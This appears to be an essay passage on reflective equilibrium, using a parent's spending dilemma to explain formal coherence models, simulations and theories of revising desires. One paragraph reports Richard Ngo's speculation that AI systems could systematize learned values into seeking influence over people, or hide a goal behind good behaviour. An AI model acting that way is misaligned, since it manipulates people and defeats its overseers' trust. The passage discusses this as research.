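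Nadia could also use what Rawls called a device of representation, an imagined situation in which people choose principles under conditions that seem fair. In his device, the original position, they choose without knowing who they will be. Nadia could ask which rule about family spending she would choose if she might turn out to be the parent, the daughter or the sick stranger. She doesn't have to accept the result, but it gives her a new argument for that rule if she is surer that this way of choosing is fair than she is of any particular rule.

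Her beliefs about other subjects matter too, because whether she may put her daughter first could depend on what children need from their parents and how much good a donation does. Rawls doubted that anyone could survey every plausible principle and every relevant argument, so he compared his theory with a few familiar rivals and claimed only that this brought him closer to that ideal.

Any of these beliefs can be revised. Rawls started from the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but he called even these "provisional fixed points". A person may end up with a radically different sense of justice. Michael DePaul emphasises this possibility and compares it to a conversion, as when someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and rejects most of what she used to believe. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments slightly more protection. She thinks people need some reason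 to give one up, because otherwise they could make their beliefs cohere by ignoring whatever doesn't fit.

Daniels saw that wide equilibrium could fail to improve on narrow equilibrium. Suppose Nadia adopts the principle that parents may put their own children first, and supports it with a theory that children do badly unless their parents put them first. If she took the theory from studies of children, it gives her principle new support. But if she believes the theory only because she is so sure of a judgment the principle already fits, that judgment is counted twice, once directly and once through the theory. Daniels therefore required background theories to have some support that doesn't come from the judgments the principle already fits.

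DePaul considers this requirement unnecessary because anyone who invents background theories to suit her moral judgments isn't following the method. But people can reason in a circle without intending to, or find principles that fit by accident. For example, the lessons cost £950, and Nadia may never have approved of spending more than £1,000 on her daughter in a year. A principle that parents may spend up to £1,000 a year on a child would fit all her judgments, though nothing else she believes makes that figure important. She could discover the problem by looking for independent support for the principle, as Daniels suggests, or, as DePaul prefers, by considering more cases, such as a child who needs a £1,200 wheelchair.

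### A formal model

These instructions cover what Nadia should think about, but not when she should change a judgment rather than a principle. Beisbart and colleagues tried to specify exactly when to change each, using a model simple enough to run on a computer.

The model starts with a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences on a topic and their negations. A fixed set of valid arguments connects them. Beisbart and colleagues present this as a model of narrow equilibrium. But they suggest that the arguments can also rely on background theories that are taken for granted, so the model can represent part of what makes an equilibrium wide.

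In the model, a person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict one another once the arguments are taken into account. Her theory is a set of sentences from the same pool that serve as her principles, and it must be fully consistent. Any sentence can be a principle, however particular, so the model follows Rawls in ranking no level above another.

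Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, score a combination of commitments and theory. In the formulas, *N* is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

- Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It equals 1 − (*x*/*N*)², where *x* is a total of penalties: 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence the theory implies on which the person has no view.
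- Systematicity measures how much the theory implies from how few principles. It equals 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*q*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *q* is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves.
- Faithfulness measures how far the person has kept her initial commitments. It equals 1 − (*y*/*N*)², where *y* is the number she has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

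The overall score is a weighted sum:

*Z* = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness.

The three weights add up to 1. This weighted sum has the same form as the one used to rank Nadia's spending options, but it scores whole sets of beliefs.

The person starts from her initial commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest *Z*. She then keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest *Z*. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. If several choices tie, she keeps her present one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. The process must end because every change raises *Z* and there are only finitely many combinations.

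Because she changes her theory and her commitments in turn, she may stop without finding a better combination that she could reach only by changing both at once. Beisbart and colleagues call a combination with the highest possible *Z* a global optimum. A global optimum is an equilibrium state if its theory and commitments are also consistent with each other. A full equilibrium state is a global optimum in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

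### Nadia's case by hand

Suppose Nadia's list contains four sentences:

- s1: Everyone's suffering counts equally in my choices.
- s2: Paying for the lessons was right.
- s3: I may not put my family first.
- s4: I ought to give to strangers.

Suppose s1 is read strictly, so that it implies both s3 and s4. Suppose also that the money would have done more good elsewhere, so that s3 implies s2 is false. Nadia starts by accepting s1, s2 and s4, and has not thought about s3. None of her commitments is the negation of another, but they are inconsistent, because s1 implies s3, and s3 implies that s2 is false.

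Nadia first chooses a theory. The theory s1 implies s1, s3, s4 and the denial of s2. It contradicts one of her commitments, for a penalty of 1, and adds s3, for a penalty of 0.3, so its account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. A theory with s2 and s4 as its principles has the same account, because it contradicts s1 and implies that s3 is false. But it has two principles and implies four sentences, so its systematicity is 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375, whereas s1 alone scores 1. No other theory has a higher account. Nadia therefore chooses s1 as long as systematicity has a weight above zero.

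Next she revises her commitments. She should accept s3, because her theory implies it and adding it doesn't reduce faithfulness. She can then keep s2 or reverse it. If she keeps it, her theory contradicts one commitment out of four, so account is 0.9375 and faithfulness is 1. If she reverses it, account is 1 and faithfulness is 0.9375.

The table compares these choices with some alternatives. The first *Z* column uses the weights in Beisbart and colleagues' examples: 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The second uses 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

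| Nadia's commitments | Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z*, first weights | *Z*, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | s1 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.963 | 0.979 |
| Keeps s2, adds s3 | s1 | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Reverses s2, adds s3 | s1 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| Drops s2 without denying it, adds s3 | s1 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.992 | 0.974 |
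| Reverses s1, denies s3, keeps s2 and s4 | s2 and s4 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| Reverses s1, denies s3, drops s4, keeps s2 | s2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.900 |

With the first weights, Nadia concludes that she was wrong to pay for the lessons. A further round changes nothing, so she stops in a full equilibrium state. With the second weights, she keeps her verdict and also accepts s3, which contradicts it. She stops there too. No other combination scores higher, but this is not an equilibrium state because her commitments are inconsistent.

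Her decision depends only on whether account or faithfulness has more weight. She loses αA/16 by keeping s2 and αF/16 by reversing it, so she reverses it exactly when αA is larger. If the two weights are equal, she picks at random.

If systematicity has any weight, keeping her verdict (s2) and dropping the principle (s1) is never her best option, whatever the other weights are. Giving up s1 reduces faithfulness at least as much as giving up s2, and she would then need two principles to imply both s2 and s4. Nothing in the model favours s1 for being general, but a general sentence usually implies more than a particular one, which has much the same effect here.

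### Changing the list, the arguments or her confidence

Nadia gives up her verdict partly because nothing else on the list explains it. Suppose she adds s5, the earlier principle that people should look after whoever they are best placed to help, and suppose it implies both s2 and s4, so that she can derive the lessons and the donations from a single principle. With the first weights, s1 and s5 tie as her first theory. If she happens to pick s1, she ends up condemning the lessons, and if she picks s5, she ends up rejecting equal concern. Both results are full equilibrium states with a *Z* of 0.996. The choice of what to list can therefore affect the outcome as much as the choice of weights, which is one reason for Rawls's advice to consider many principles.

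She could also question the argument from s1 to s3. On the mild reading of s1, things besides suffering can count too, so s1 doesn't imply s3. Her three starting commitments are then consistent, and with the second weights she keeps them all. Her theory is s1, which is compatible with her verdict but doesn't imply it, so she is in an equilibrium state but not a full one. With the first weights, she drops the verdict even though nothing contradicts it, because her theory doesn't imply it and these weights penalize an unexplained commitment more than the loss of an initial one.

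Freivogel illustrates this with the trolley problem. A person believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five. These judgments are consistent. One possible principle is that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person adopts the principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley. This outcome scores 0.994, compared with 0.913 if she used her three original judgments as separate principles.

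Many people are more confident that the bystander may divert the trolley than they are in any principle that forbids it. Beisbart and colleagues' model can't represent this difference because it gives every commitment the same weight. They left out differences in confidence to keep the model simple, and say these would be easy to add to its measures of account and faithfulness.

Adding them to Nadia's case has a strange result. Suppose she is so sure of s2 that losing or contradicting it counts double. Under the first weights, she begins with s2 and s4 as her theory and gives up equal concern. She then adopts s2 alone because it is a simpler theory, and drops s4 because s2 doesn't imply it. She ends up with "paying for the lessons was right" as her only principle and no longer thinks she ought to give to strangers.

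The fault here is in the measure of systematicity. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) point out in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* that any theory with a single principle scores 1, however little it implies. A verdict about one set of music lessons therefore scores the same as a principle covering everyone's suffering. They discuss several replacements, but none meets all the conditions they would like such a measure to satisfy.

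### Who sets the weights?

Beisbart and colleagues see the need for weights as a discovery about the method, because most earlier writers on reflective equilibrium hardly mentioned such trade-offs. Richard Brandt, for example, complained that the method is too conservative. In the model, how conservative the method is depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

They consider three ways of choosing the weights. Philosophers might look for the weights that give the most plausible results and make them part of the method itself. But someone who is certain that Nadia was right to buy the lessons will find weights implausible if they overturn her verdict. The weights may instead vary with the topic. It could make sense to stay closer to initial judgments about bringing up children, where people have plenty of experience, than about population growth in the distant future, though somebody still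 has to decide how much closer.

Alternatively, each person could set her own weights. This is a fairly good description of how people actually reason, but Beisbart and colleagues admit that the method would then give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary. Nadia would need a view about how far to trust what she already thinks when it doesn't fit a simple theory. That view is a meta-preference, which the model has to take as given. She could reflect on it too, but she would then have to decide how much weight to give her present view of it.

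The model still makes her disagreement with her friend more precise. If they share the four sentences and the arguments but reach different conclusions about the lessons, they must disagree about whether fitting a theory matters more than keeping one's initial judgments. They could discuss that directly, perhaps by considering cases where one of them gave up a firm judgment for a theory and later regretted it.

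### How often does the process succeed?

Beisbart and colleagues first tested the model on one set of arguments connecting seven sentences. When they started from 500 random sets of commitments, 95 per cent of the end points were global optima, and 75 per cent of those were also full equilibrium states, so about 71 per cent of all end points were both. When they used four chosen sets of starting commitments and varied the weights at random, that share was about 57 per cent.

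Freivogel and Cacean ran a much broader test. They generated 200 sets of arguments at random, with 20 random starting points for each size of sentence pool, and tried 36 combinations of weights. They also compared the original model with three variants, for a total of 576,000 simulation set-ups. Two variants let the person change her view of only one sentence in each revision, and two use linear measures, so that a second departure from the theory or from her initial commitments adds no more penalty than the first. One variant does both. The original model squares the penalties, so each further departure adds a larger one, and Freivogel and Cacean note that nobody has given a reason for squaring them.

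| Version of the model | End points that are global optima | End points that are full equilibrium states | End points with consistent commitments | Consistent end points from inconsistent starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 9% | 73% | 46% |
| Linear measures | 73% | 23% | 73% | 42% |
| One change at a time | 33% | 5% | 69% | 45% |
| Linear, one change at a time | 45% | 20% | 82% | 64% |

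The original model still usually ends at a global optimum, but it reaches a full equilibrium state only 9 per cent of the time. Only 11.5 per cent of all the global optima that Freivogel and Cacean calculated for it were full equilibrium states, so better searching would not help much. The weights alone probably don't explain the drop from the earlier results, since Beisbart and colleagues still got about 57 per cent when they varied the weights. In their set of arguments, two sentences each implied or ruled out four others, and few random sets will contain principles as useful as these.

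A person may not need a full equilibrium state. If Nadia wants to understand her own views better, a consistent set of commitments that her theory mostly explains could be enough. Failing to reach consistency is more serious. Freivogel and Cacean describe the overall rates of consistency as satisfactorily high, but many of the simulated people had consistent commitments to begin with. In the original model, 96 per cent of end points were consistent when the initial commitments were consistent, compared with 46 per cent when they were not. The 46 per cent figure is more relevant to someone who, like Nadia, turns to reflective equilibrium because her judgments conflict.

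These rates depend heavily on the weights. Freivogel and Cacean report that in the linear versions, global optima are always consistent if account has more weight than faithfulness, while an initial inconsistency always remains if faithfulness has more. The same rule determined the outcome in Nadia's case, although her case used the original measures.

With those measures, the rule changes when there is more than one clash. Suppose Nadia also believes that paying for the family holiday was right, and s3 implies that it wasn't. If she keeps s1 as her theory, keeping both verdicts reduces account four times as much as keeping one, and reversing both reduces faithfulness four times as much as reversing one. Unless one of the two weights is more than three times the other, her best choice is to reverse one verdict and keep the other. She would then condemn either the holiday or the lessons, defend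 the other, and remain inconsistent. She removes both clashes only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness.

The percentages come from random sentences and random starting commitments, not people's considered judgments, so Nadia can't use them to estimate her chance of success. The simulations are also small, with no more than nine sentences and their negations. A reconstruction of one of Judith Jarvis Thomson's articles on the trolley problem needed 25 sentences, which allows about 850 billion different sets of commitments. Nobody could compare them all, so a real person has to change a few views at a time. Freivogel and Cacean found that simulations that worked this way reached a global optimum less often as the number of sentences grew.

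## Can goals and desires be brought into equilibrium in the same way?

Rawls designed reflective equilibrium for judgments, but many of Nadia's values are desires. She wants her daughter to play the cello well and to outplay the neighbours' children, and she wants strangers to get treatment.

Clashing desires need not involve a mistake, so a person may have no reason to give one up. In *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Hills (2008) imagines a man with five dollars who meets collectors for two charities and wants to give five dollars to each. He gives it all to one. It would not have been better if he had never wanted to give to the other, and most people would probably think more of him for wanting to give to both.

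Principles also imply judgments about cases, whereas desires are connected more loosely. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of someone who values honesty because it enables trust, values family as part of a flourishing life, and looks after her health to be there for her children, and points out that a ranking of options leaves out all these connections. To look for an equilibrium among her desires, Nadia therefore has to know what she wants the lessons and the donation for, as well as which she prefers.

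Desires are also harder to give up, because a person can conclude that there is no reason to have a desire and still have it.

### Adding a more general desire

The philosopher Michael Smith stays closest to Rawls. In "Internal Reasons" (1995), reviewed in Overton (1996), Smith suggests that a person ask whether her desires would make more sense together if she added a more general one that justified the specific ones. If they would, Smith thinks the enlarged set is rationally preferable. Reasoning this way "creates new underived desires and destroys old", meaning desires that don't depend on any other.

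Suppose Nadia wants to sit up with her daughter when the girl is ill, to cover shifts for a colleague whose husband is in hospital, and to buy breakfast for the man who sleeps outside her station. She has never derived any of these desires from the others. She now considers a more general desire, to look after whoever she is best placed to help. It would explain all three and give her a new desire, to look in on the elderly man downstairs. It would not support her wish that her daughter outplay the neighbours' children. According to Hills, Smith expects people to be inclined to discard desires they can't fit into the system.

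It isn't obvious how a person could acquire a desire by noticing that it would fit well with her others. Smith's explanation relies on beliefs. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg, 2024) describes his view that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires coherent and unified. Suppose Nadia comes to believe that she would want to visit the man downstairs if she were fully rational, but feels no wish to go. Smith says that her belief and her desires are then in "disequilibrium", and that she would be more coherent if she acquired the desire.

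So on Smith's account, Nadia mostly argues about what is desirable, which is a matter of judgment, and her desires should follow that judgment. But she could also make her beliefs and desires match by giving up the belief. Smith also accepts that someone with a false belief gains a kind of coherence by having the matching desire. Huck Finn would have become more coherent in this respect if he had learned to want Jim returned to slavery.

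Hills also disputes that reason requires people to unify their desires at all. He imagines liking greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant, and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. He might generalise, become fond of dogs, and so like the first Scottish terrier he meets, or he might not generalise, and dislike it. Neither seems irrational. Overton similarly sees no obvious reason why a person should want to justify all her desires systematically, or why reasoning couldn't leave some arbitrary ones alone.

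In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) defends the more limited claim that *some* of the things people want for their own sake can be criticized for lacking generality, coherence or unity. He has given up his earlier argument that all ideal reasoners would end up with the same desires. The limited claim is plausible for desires that come with reasons. If Nadia wants to help her colleague because the colleague is exhausted and has nobody else, the same reason applies to helping the man downstairs, and she should be able to say why she doesn't want to help him. If she just likes the sound of the cello, she has no reason that could extend to the trumpet. Smith's method therefore works best when Nadia's reasons apply to more cases than her desires cover, and it helps little with desires she has for no reason.

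### Making the end more precise

In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), Henry Richardson proposed resolving conflicts by specifying a general end, which means saying more exactly when, where and how it applies. The person keeps all her existing ends and adds no new ones. Nadia might decide that everyone's suffering counts equally in her *public* decisions, such as how she votes and how she shares out the hardship fund she helps to run at work. Paying for lessons isn't a public decision, so her principle no longer conflicts with her verdict.

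*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), which criticises the method, explains the test that Richardson uses to separate real specifications from other changes to a principle. The new principle must cover fewer kinds of act than the old one, and any act that satisfies the new one must also satisfy the old. Richardson used this test to question a well-known example from medical ethics, in which "respect patients' autonomy" becomes "follow a patient's advance directive". A doctor who followed a directive that the patient no longer agreed with but had never changed would not be respecting his autonomy.

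Nadia's new principle seems to pass. When she treats all applicants to the hardship fund equally, she also follows her original principle. The principle "Give to whichever charity the company recommends" would fail, because she could obey it and still ignore most of the suffering she could relieve.

But an obvious excuse can pass this test too. If Nadia decided that everyone's suffering counts equally on Tuesdays, whatever she did on a Tuesday to satisfy the new principle would also satisfy the old one. The test ensures that the narrower principle requires nothing foreign to the original, but it doesn't show that she was entitled to leave the rest out. For that, she needs a reason for limiting the principle as she does. Richardson's own standard is that a specification should make a person's principles support one another more. Nadia can say that the money in the fund isn't hers, that she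 holds it for all the applicants, and that favouring one would wrong the others, but she has no similar reason for limiting the principle to Tuesdays.

A real reason will also have consequences Nadia dislikes. If her sister applies to the fund, Nadia has to treat her like everyone else. If she looks for another exception instead, her friend may fairly conclude that the first one was also an excuse.

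Even a good reason for being impartial at work doesn't show that she may be partial at home. She could have specified her principle differently, so that everyone's suffering counts equally once she has met her family's basic needs. That version has some merit, and it would probably rule out the music lessons. To choose between the two versions, she has to decide how much a child's music matters compared with a stranger's illness, which is what she hoped to avoid.

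*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* makes this complaint in general terms, arguing that specifying a principle usually involves weighing the conflicting values and that the finished rule hides the weighing. In one of Richardson's examples, parents ask doctors to stop feeding a severely malformed newborn. He specifies the rule against killing so that it doesn't cover a human being who lacks the potential for self-consciousness, or who has that potential but would be better off dead. Somebody still has to weigh the child's prospects to judge whether the child would be better off dead.

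The paper recommends stating the weighing openly. If Nadia says £950 is a modest sum for something that means so much to her daughter, she can see that she should reconsider when the fee triples. If she remembers only that her principle applies to public decisions, she has no reason to reconsider at any price. A later paper, *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020), argues that neither specifying nor weighing is enough without an account of what is good and bad for people, since both rely on one.

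*Brevi riflessioni sullo specificazionismo morale, e i suoi limiti* (2025) finds specification useful for resolving merely apparent conflicts and less effective in hard cases. Nadia may never have meant that strangers' suffering should count equally when she buys her daughter a birthday present. If so, she is specifying the principle to state more accurately what she already believed, and the conflict was only apparent. But if she did mean it, she is changing her mind about something important, and calling that a clarification would be misleading.

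### Simpler values and narrower ones

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process in which someone comes to see her old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. He compares this to the way Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Physicists trade simplicity against fit with the data. A person revising her values has no such data, so in Ngo's account she trades simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping the values and goals she already has. This trade-off is close to the one between systematicity and faithfulness in the formal model.

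Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This gives them clear answers to questions their older values left open, but they must accept many conclusions that most people find repugnant. Ngo therefore thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Other people systematize their values with less disruption. For example, a person who dislikes litter, oil spills and the felling of old trees may come to think of herself as an environmentalist while keeping all of those dislikes.

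The opposite process is concretization, in which a value becomes narrower. One of Ngo's examples is someone who first cares about friendship in general and gradually comes to care mostly about a few particular friends. Before Nadia had a daughter, she may have wanted to be good to children. Now she wants her daughter to be happy and rarely thinks about other children. This resembles specification, but it can happen without Nadia deciding anything. When she specifies a principle, she still accepts it and says where it applies, whereas concretization may leave her without the broad value.

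Ngo developed these ideas mainly to explain how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals. A system might learn in training to value appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections with people, and later come to treat both as cases of gaining influence over people. But a system that valued obedience and human morality might end up wanting to do what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. Concretization could also help. If a system behaved well only to reach a hidden goal that hardly ever affected what it did, further training might remove the goal and leave the good behaviour. Ngo agreed that all this was very speculative, and expected that AI systems might systematize their values much less than people do.

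One reader asked why anyone who values three things would switch to valuing a fourth just because it summarised them neatly. Someone who loves two people might work to improve the whole economy they live in as a means of helping them, but she would have no reason to stop caring about them for their own sake. Ngo replied that older values are often too vague to keep unchanged. Before Darwin, people had a muddled idea that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, and his theory replaced that idea with a better one. Similarly, a person with two moral rules may have no way to decide cases where they clash, and may be unsure what counts as lying. She can keep her values as they are and put up with the gaps, or simplify them and accept that they may change a great deal.

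Ngo is right that vague values cause trouble, but that is a reason to make them more precise, and precise values can be complicated. Another reader pointed out that someone could settle a clash by adding an exception to one of the rules, much as chess experts' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions. The preference for simplicity therefore needs a separate defence. A third reader suggested that people acquire this preference from forming beliefs, where it works well, and then apply it to values, where it may make no sense.

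Some readers also doubted that systematization happens as often as people report. One remarked that many self-described hardcore utilitarians seem to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Another compared a person's stated principle to a map. A person may follow the map when it conflicts with what she really values, but she will probably feel bad because she still has those values. These are impressions rather than findings, though they fit Velleman's doubts about people who disown a motive.

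Suppose Nadia announces that she cares only about everyone's welfare, and that her devotion to her daughter matters only for its results. She could test this by asking whether she would be content to spend her evenings with some other child who would benefit slightly more. If the idea appals her, she has changed her description of her values more than the values themselves. Her reaction would show only that she still has the old value, not that it was right. Ngo thinks it undesirable to systematize one's values completely or to conserve them completely, and says that nobody yet has the theory of cognition and morality needed to find the right balance.

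### Goals as a network

In *Deliberative coherence* (1996), Elijah Millgram and Paul Thagard argue that the right plan is often the most coherent one. *Inference to the best plan* (Thagard and Millgram, 1997) describes how this works. An action coheres with a goal that it helps to achieve, but the more other actions the goal requires, the weaker the coherence. Two goals or actions are incoherent if a person can't achieve or perform both, and weakly incoherent if doing so would be difficult. Some goals also have a priority of their own, which may come from biological needs, indoctrination or comparison with other people.

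Thagard and Millgram turned this into a computer program called DECO. It represents each goal and action as a unit in a network, with positive links between those that cohere and negative links between those that don't. A special unit that is always active sends activation to the goals with their own priority. The other units start at zero and adjust to one another until they settle at levels between −1 and 1. A positive level means the person should accept the goal or action, and a negative level means she should reject it.

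Thagard and Millgram's example is Howard, an expert on decisions who is unsure whether to take a job at Harvard. His basic goals are to advance science, to be happy and to keep his family happy. Moving would bring prestige, a better salary, excitement and stimulating colleagues, while staying would be more comfortable for him and his family. The program favours moving. It also gives Howard's own comfort a much lower level than his other goals, because comfort conflicts with excitement. If Thagard and Millgram give Howard's comfort and his family's comfort a priority of their own, the program favours staying.

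Nadia can work out a simpler version by hand, using the general definition in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, which Thagard wrote with Karsten Verbeurgt. Two items that fit together have a positive constraint between them, which Nadia satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two items that resist fitting together have a negative constraint, which she satisfies by accepting exactly one. She looks for the combination of accepted and rejected items that gives the satisfied constraints the greatest total weight.

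Suppose the lessons serve devotion with a weight of 0.6, the donation serves relief of suffering with a weight of 0.5, and the lessons and the donation exclude each other with a weight of 1. Devotion also has its own priority of 0.7, and relief has a priority of 0.4. These five invented weights add up to 3.2. Nadia can't satisfy every constraint, and the table shows her four best choices.

| What Nadia does | What she keeps as an end | Constraint she fails to satisfy | Weight satisfied |
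|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the lessons | Devotion only | Relief's own priority (0.4) | 2.8 |
| Pays for the lessons | Both | The donation serves relief (0.5) | 2.7 |
| Gives to the charity | Both | The lessons serve devotion (0.6) | 2.6 |
| Gives to the charity | Relief only | Devotion's own priority (0.7) | 2.5 |

The most coherent choice is to pay for the lessons and stop caring about the relief of suffering. Once Nadia has rejected the donation, her attitudes fit together better if she also rejects the end it would have served. She would keep both ends if relief had a priority above 0.5, or if she already made a small monthly payment to the charity, was determined to continue it, and gave its link with relief a weight above 0.1.

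Thagard and Millgram intend goals to be open to revision in this way. They compare goals that have their own priority to scientific evidence, which counts for a lot by itself but which scientists sometimes reject. The comparison is weakest in a case like Nadia's. A scientist who throws out an odd measurement suspects a fault in the instrument. Nadia doesn't suspect that anything is wrong with her concern for strangers. She has only found that she can't afford to act on it this year. Anyone who agrees with Williams that a person can reasonably regret not meeting a claim will think Nadia should keep the goal and accept the lower score.

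### Why it can pay to think before choosing

London and Mohseni hold a person's ends fixed and ask whether she should expect to gain by thinking more carefully about her options. They model this thinking as refinement, in which she splits an act into two ways of doing it that she had not distinguished. In their example, a baker and a tree specialist quarrel over a rare orange. "Divide the orange" turns out to include giving the baker the rind and the specialist the seeds, which suits both better than half an orange each.

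Nadia might split "pay for the lessons" into private lessons and a place in a children's ensemble that costs the same. She doesn't yet know how she will value the two. London and Mohseni assume that her present valuation of the undivided act equals the valuation she expects to have of it after refinement. In symbols,

*U* = the expected value of *q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂.

Here *U* is her present score for paying for lessons, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the scores she will give to private lessons and the ensemble once she has thought about them. She will then also give a probability *q* to choosing private lessons, given that she pays for lessons of some kind. The assumption rules out her expecting the lessons to look better, on average, after more thought. If she expected that, she should already score them higher.

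They also assume that there is some chance the two versions will differ in value, and that she gives each some probability. The theorem then follows, because the larger of two different numbers is always greater than any average that gives weight to both. Before refinement, Nadia is in effect valuing an average of the two versions, but afterwards she can choose the better one. The value she expects from choosing after refinement is therefore higher than the value of her best option now.

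With a weight of 0.7 on devotion, the earlier scores give the lessons 6.6 and the donation 5.1. Suppose Nadia assigns equal probability to private lessons and the ensemble, and her thinking has two equally likely results.

| What she finds she cares about in the lessons | Private lessons | Ensemble | Average | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastering the cello | 7.4 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Playing with other children | 5.6 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 8.6 |

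The mean of the two averages is 6.6, as the assumption requires. The better versions average 8.0, so she should expect to gain 1.4 points by thinking first, even though she doesn't expect lessons in general to turn out better than she thought.

Thinking takes time, so London and Mohseni also work out when to stop. If each refinement brings a smaller expected gain than the last, she should continue only while the next gain is at least as large as what she loses by making it. Suppose each evening of thought takes away 0.4 points, and successive evenings bring expected gains of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.2. She should think for two evenings and then choose, for an expected net gain of 1.1 points.

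The result depends on Nadia being able to trust her reflection. If she knows she tends to invent flattering reasons for what she has already decided, she will expect the lessons to score higher after an evening's thought, and for a bad reason. The assumption then fails, and she shouldn't make it true by raising her score now. The theorem also measures her gain by the scores she will have afterwards, so she could count as better off merely because a persuasive cello teacher had guided her thoughts.

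London and Mohseni limit the theorem to cases where a person makes her existing commitments more precise, as distinct from experiences that transform her preferences. If Nadia became a utilitarian, she would score the lessons by different values before and after, so the theorem could not show whether she had gained. Refining her commitments may also leave her original conflict unresolved. She may find an ensemble that her daughter loves, while a strict duty to relieve the most suffering still forbids her to pay for it.

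### When a desire survives every argument

These methods hold different things fixed.

| Proposal | What it holds fixed | What a person may change |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | The demand that desires match beliefs about what is desirable | Any particular desire |
| Richardson | The original ends, at least in a narrower form | When, where and how they apply |
| Ngo | A concern for simplicity and a concern for conservatism | Any other value, including whether she values it for itself |
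| Thagard and Millgram | The weights of the links and each goal's own priority | Which goals and actions she accepts |
| London and Mohseni | The commitments she already endorses | How finely she distinguishes her options |

They also differ over desires that persist despite reflection. Suppose Nadia has thought hard about her wish to see her daughter outplay the neighbours' children. She finds no good reason for it, yet she still feels it at every concert.

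Smith would say that Nadia is irrational to the extent that she has a desire she believes she would lack if she were fully rational. But as Overton explains, Smith thinks she should ask what her better self would *advise*, given her hang-ups, and not what her better self would do. A fully rational Nadia could sit in the front row and enjoy everyone's playing, but she might advise the actual Nadia to sit at the back, well away from the other parents. The desire then affects what Nadia should do without giving her any reason to satisfy it.

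Richardson's method would let Nadia limit the wish to certain situations. She could want her daughter to win at the regional competition, where everyone has entered in order to win, and not care who plays better at the neighbours' house. This is sensible if there was something worthwhile in the wish to begin with, such as pride in her daughter's hard work, but otherwise she has only made a bad desire look more acceptable.

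On Ngo's account, conservatism is a reason for Nadia to keep the wish, and simplicity may be a reason to drop it. He offers no rule for deciding between them. If she declares the wish gone just to make her goals simpler, she risks merely suppressing it.

In Thagard and Millgram's account, a desire can remain strong without determining what a person decides. An ascetic, they say, may need food and sex as much as anyone else, but his adopted spiritual goals can reduce the effect of those needs on his decisions. This is probably the most realistic description of what happens to an unwanted desire. But the program takes the priority of each goal as an input, so if Nadia's competitiveness were strong enough, it could displace her better goals in the most coherent plan.

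London and Mohseni's theorem has no step where a person argues against a desire. If Nadia's wish to see her daughter win adds half a point to the score for private lessons, it will still add half a point after she has refined her options, and it may determine which kind of lesson she picks. She has to decide whether the wish should count before she starts adding up the scores.

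## Would one person's reflection lead to a single answer?

Nadia may finish reflecting with values that fit together and still wonder whether reflecting differently would have led her to different ones. Rawls raised this worry about his own method in *A Theory of Justice*, where he asked whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether anyone could reach it. He allowed that a person's starting judgments, or the course of her reflection, might affect where she ends up, but he declined to speculate further.

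Nadia's starting views might fit more than one equilibrium, so that nothing she believes determines which to adopt. The order in which she considers arguments might then decide which one she reaches. Critics of reflective equilibrium have mostly pressed a separate question, whether people who start from different views, like Nadia and her friend, would end up agreeing. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, for instance, granted for the sake of argument that each person would reach a single result. But if Nadia could reach several by herself, reflection may not settle her conflict.

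### How often one start leads to one end

Freivogel tested this with the formal model in which a person revises her principles and her commitments in turn. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences, and ran the model on each set from two random starting points. He used weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, after searching for weights that often led to full equilibrium states. He counted only those states, because a critic can't fairly blame the method for results it could still improve.

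Whenever two options tied, he followed both. Of the 26,000 simulations, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium state, and 10,440 of these, or 77 per cent, reached exactly one. But only about 40 per cent of all the simulations reached a single full equilibrium state, while 12 per cent reached several and 48 per cent reached none.

Different starting points led to the same result much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point had exactly one full equilibrium state, only 648 (27 per cent) had the same one.

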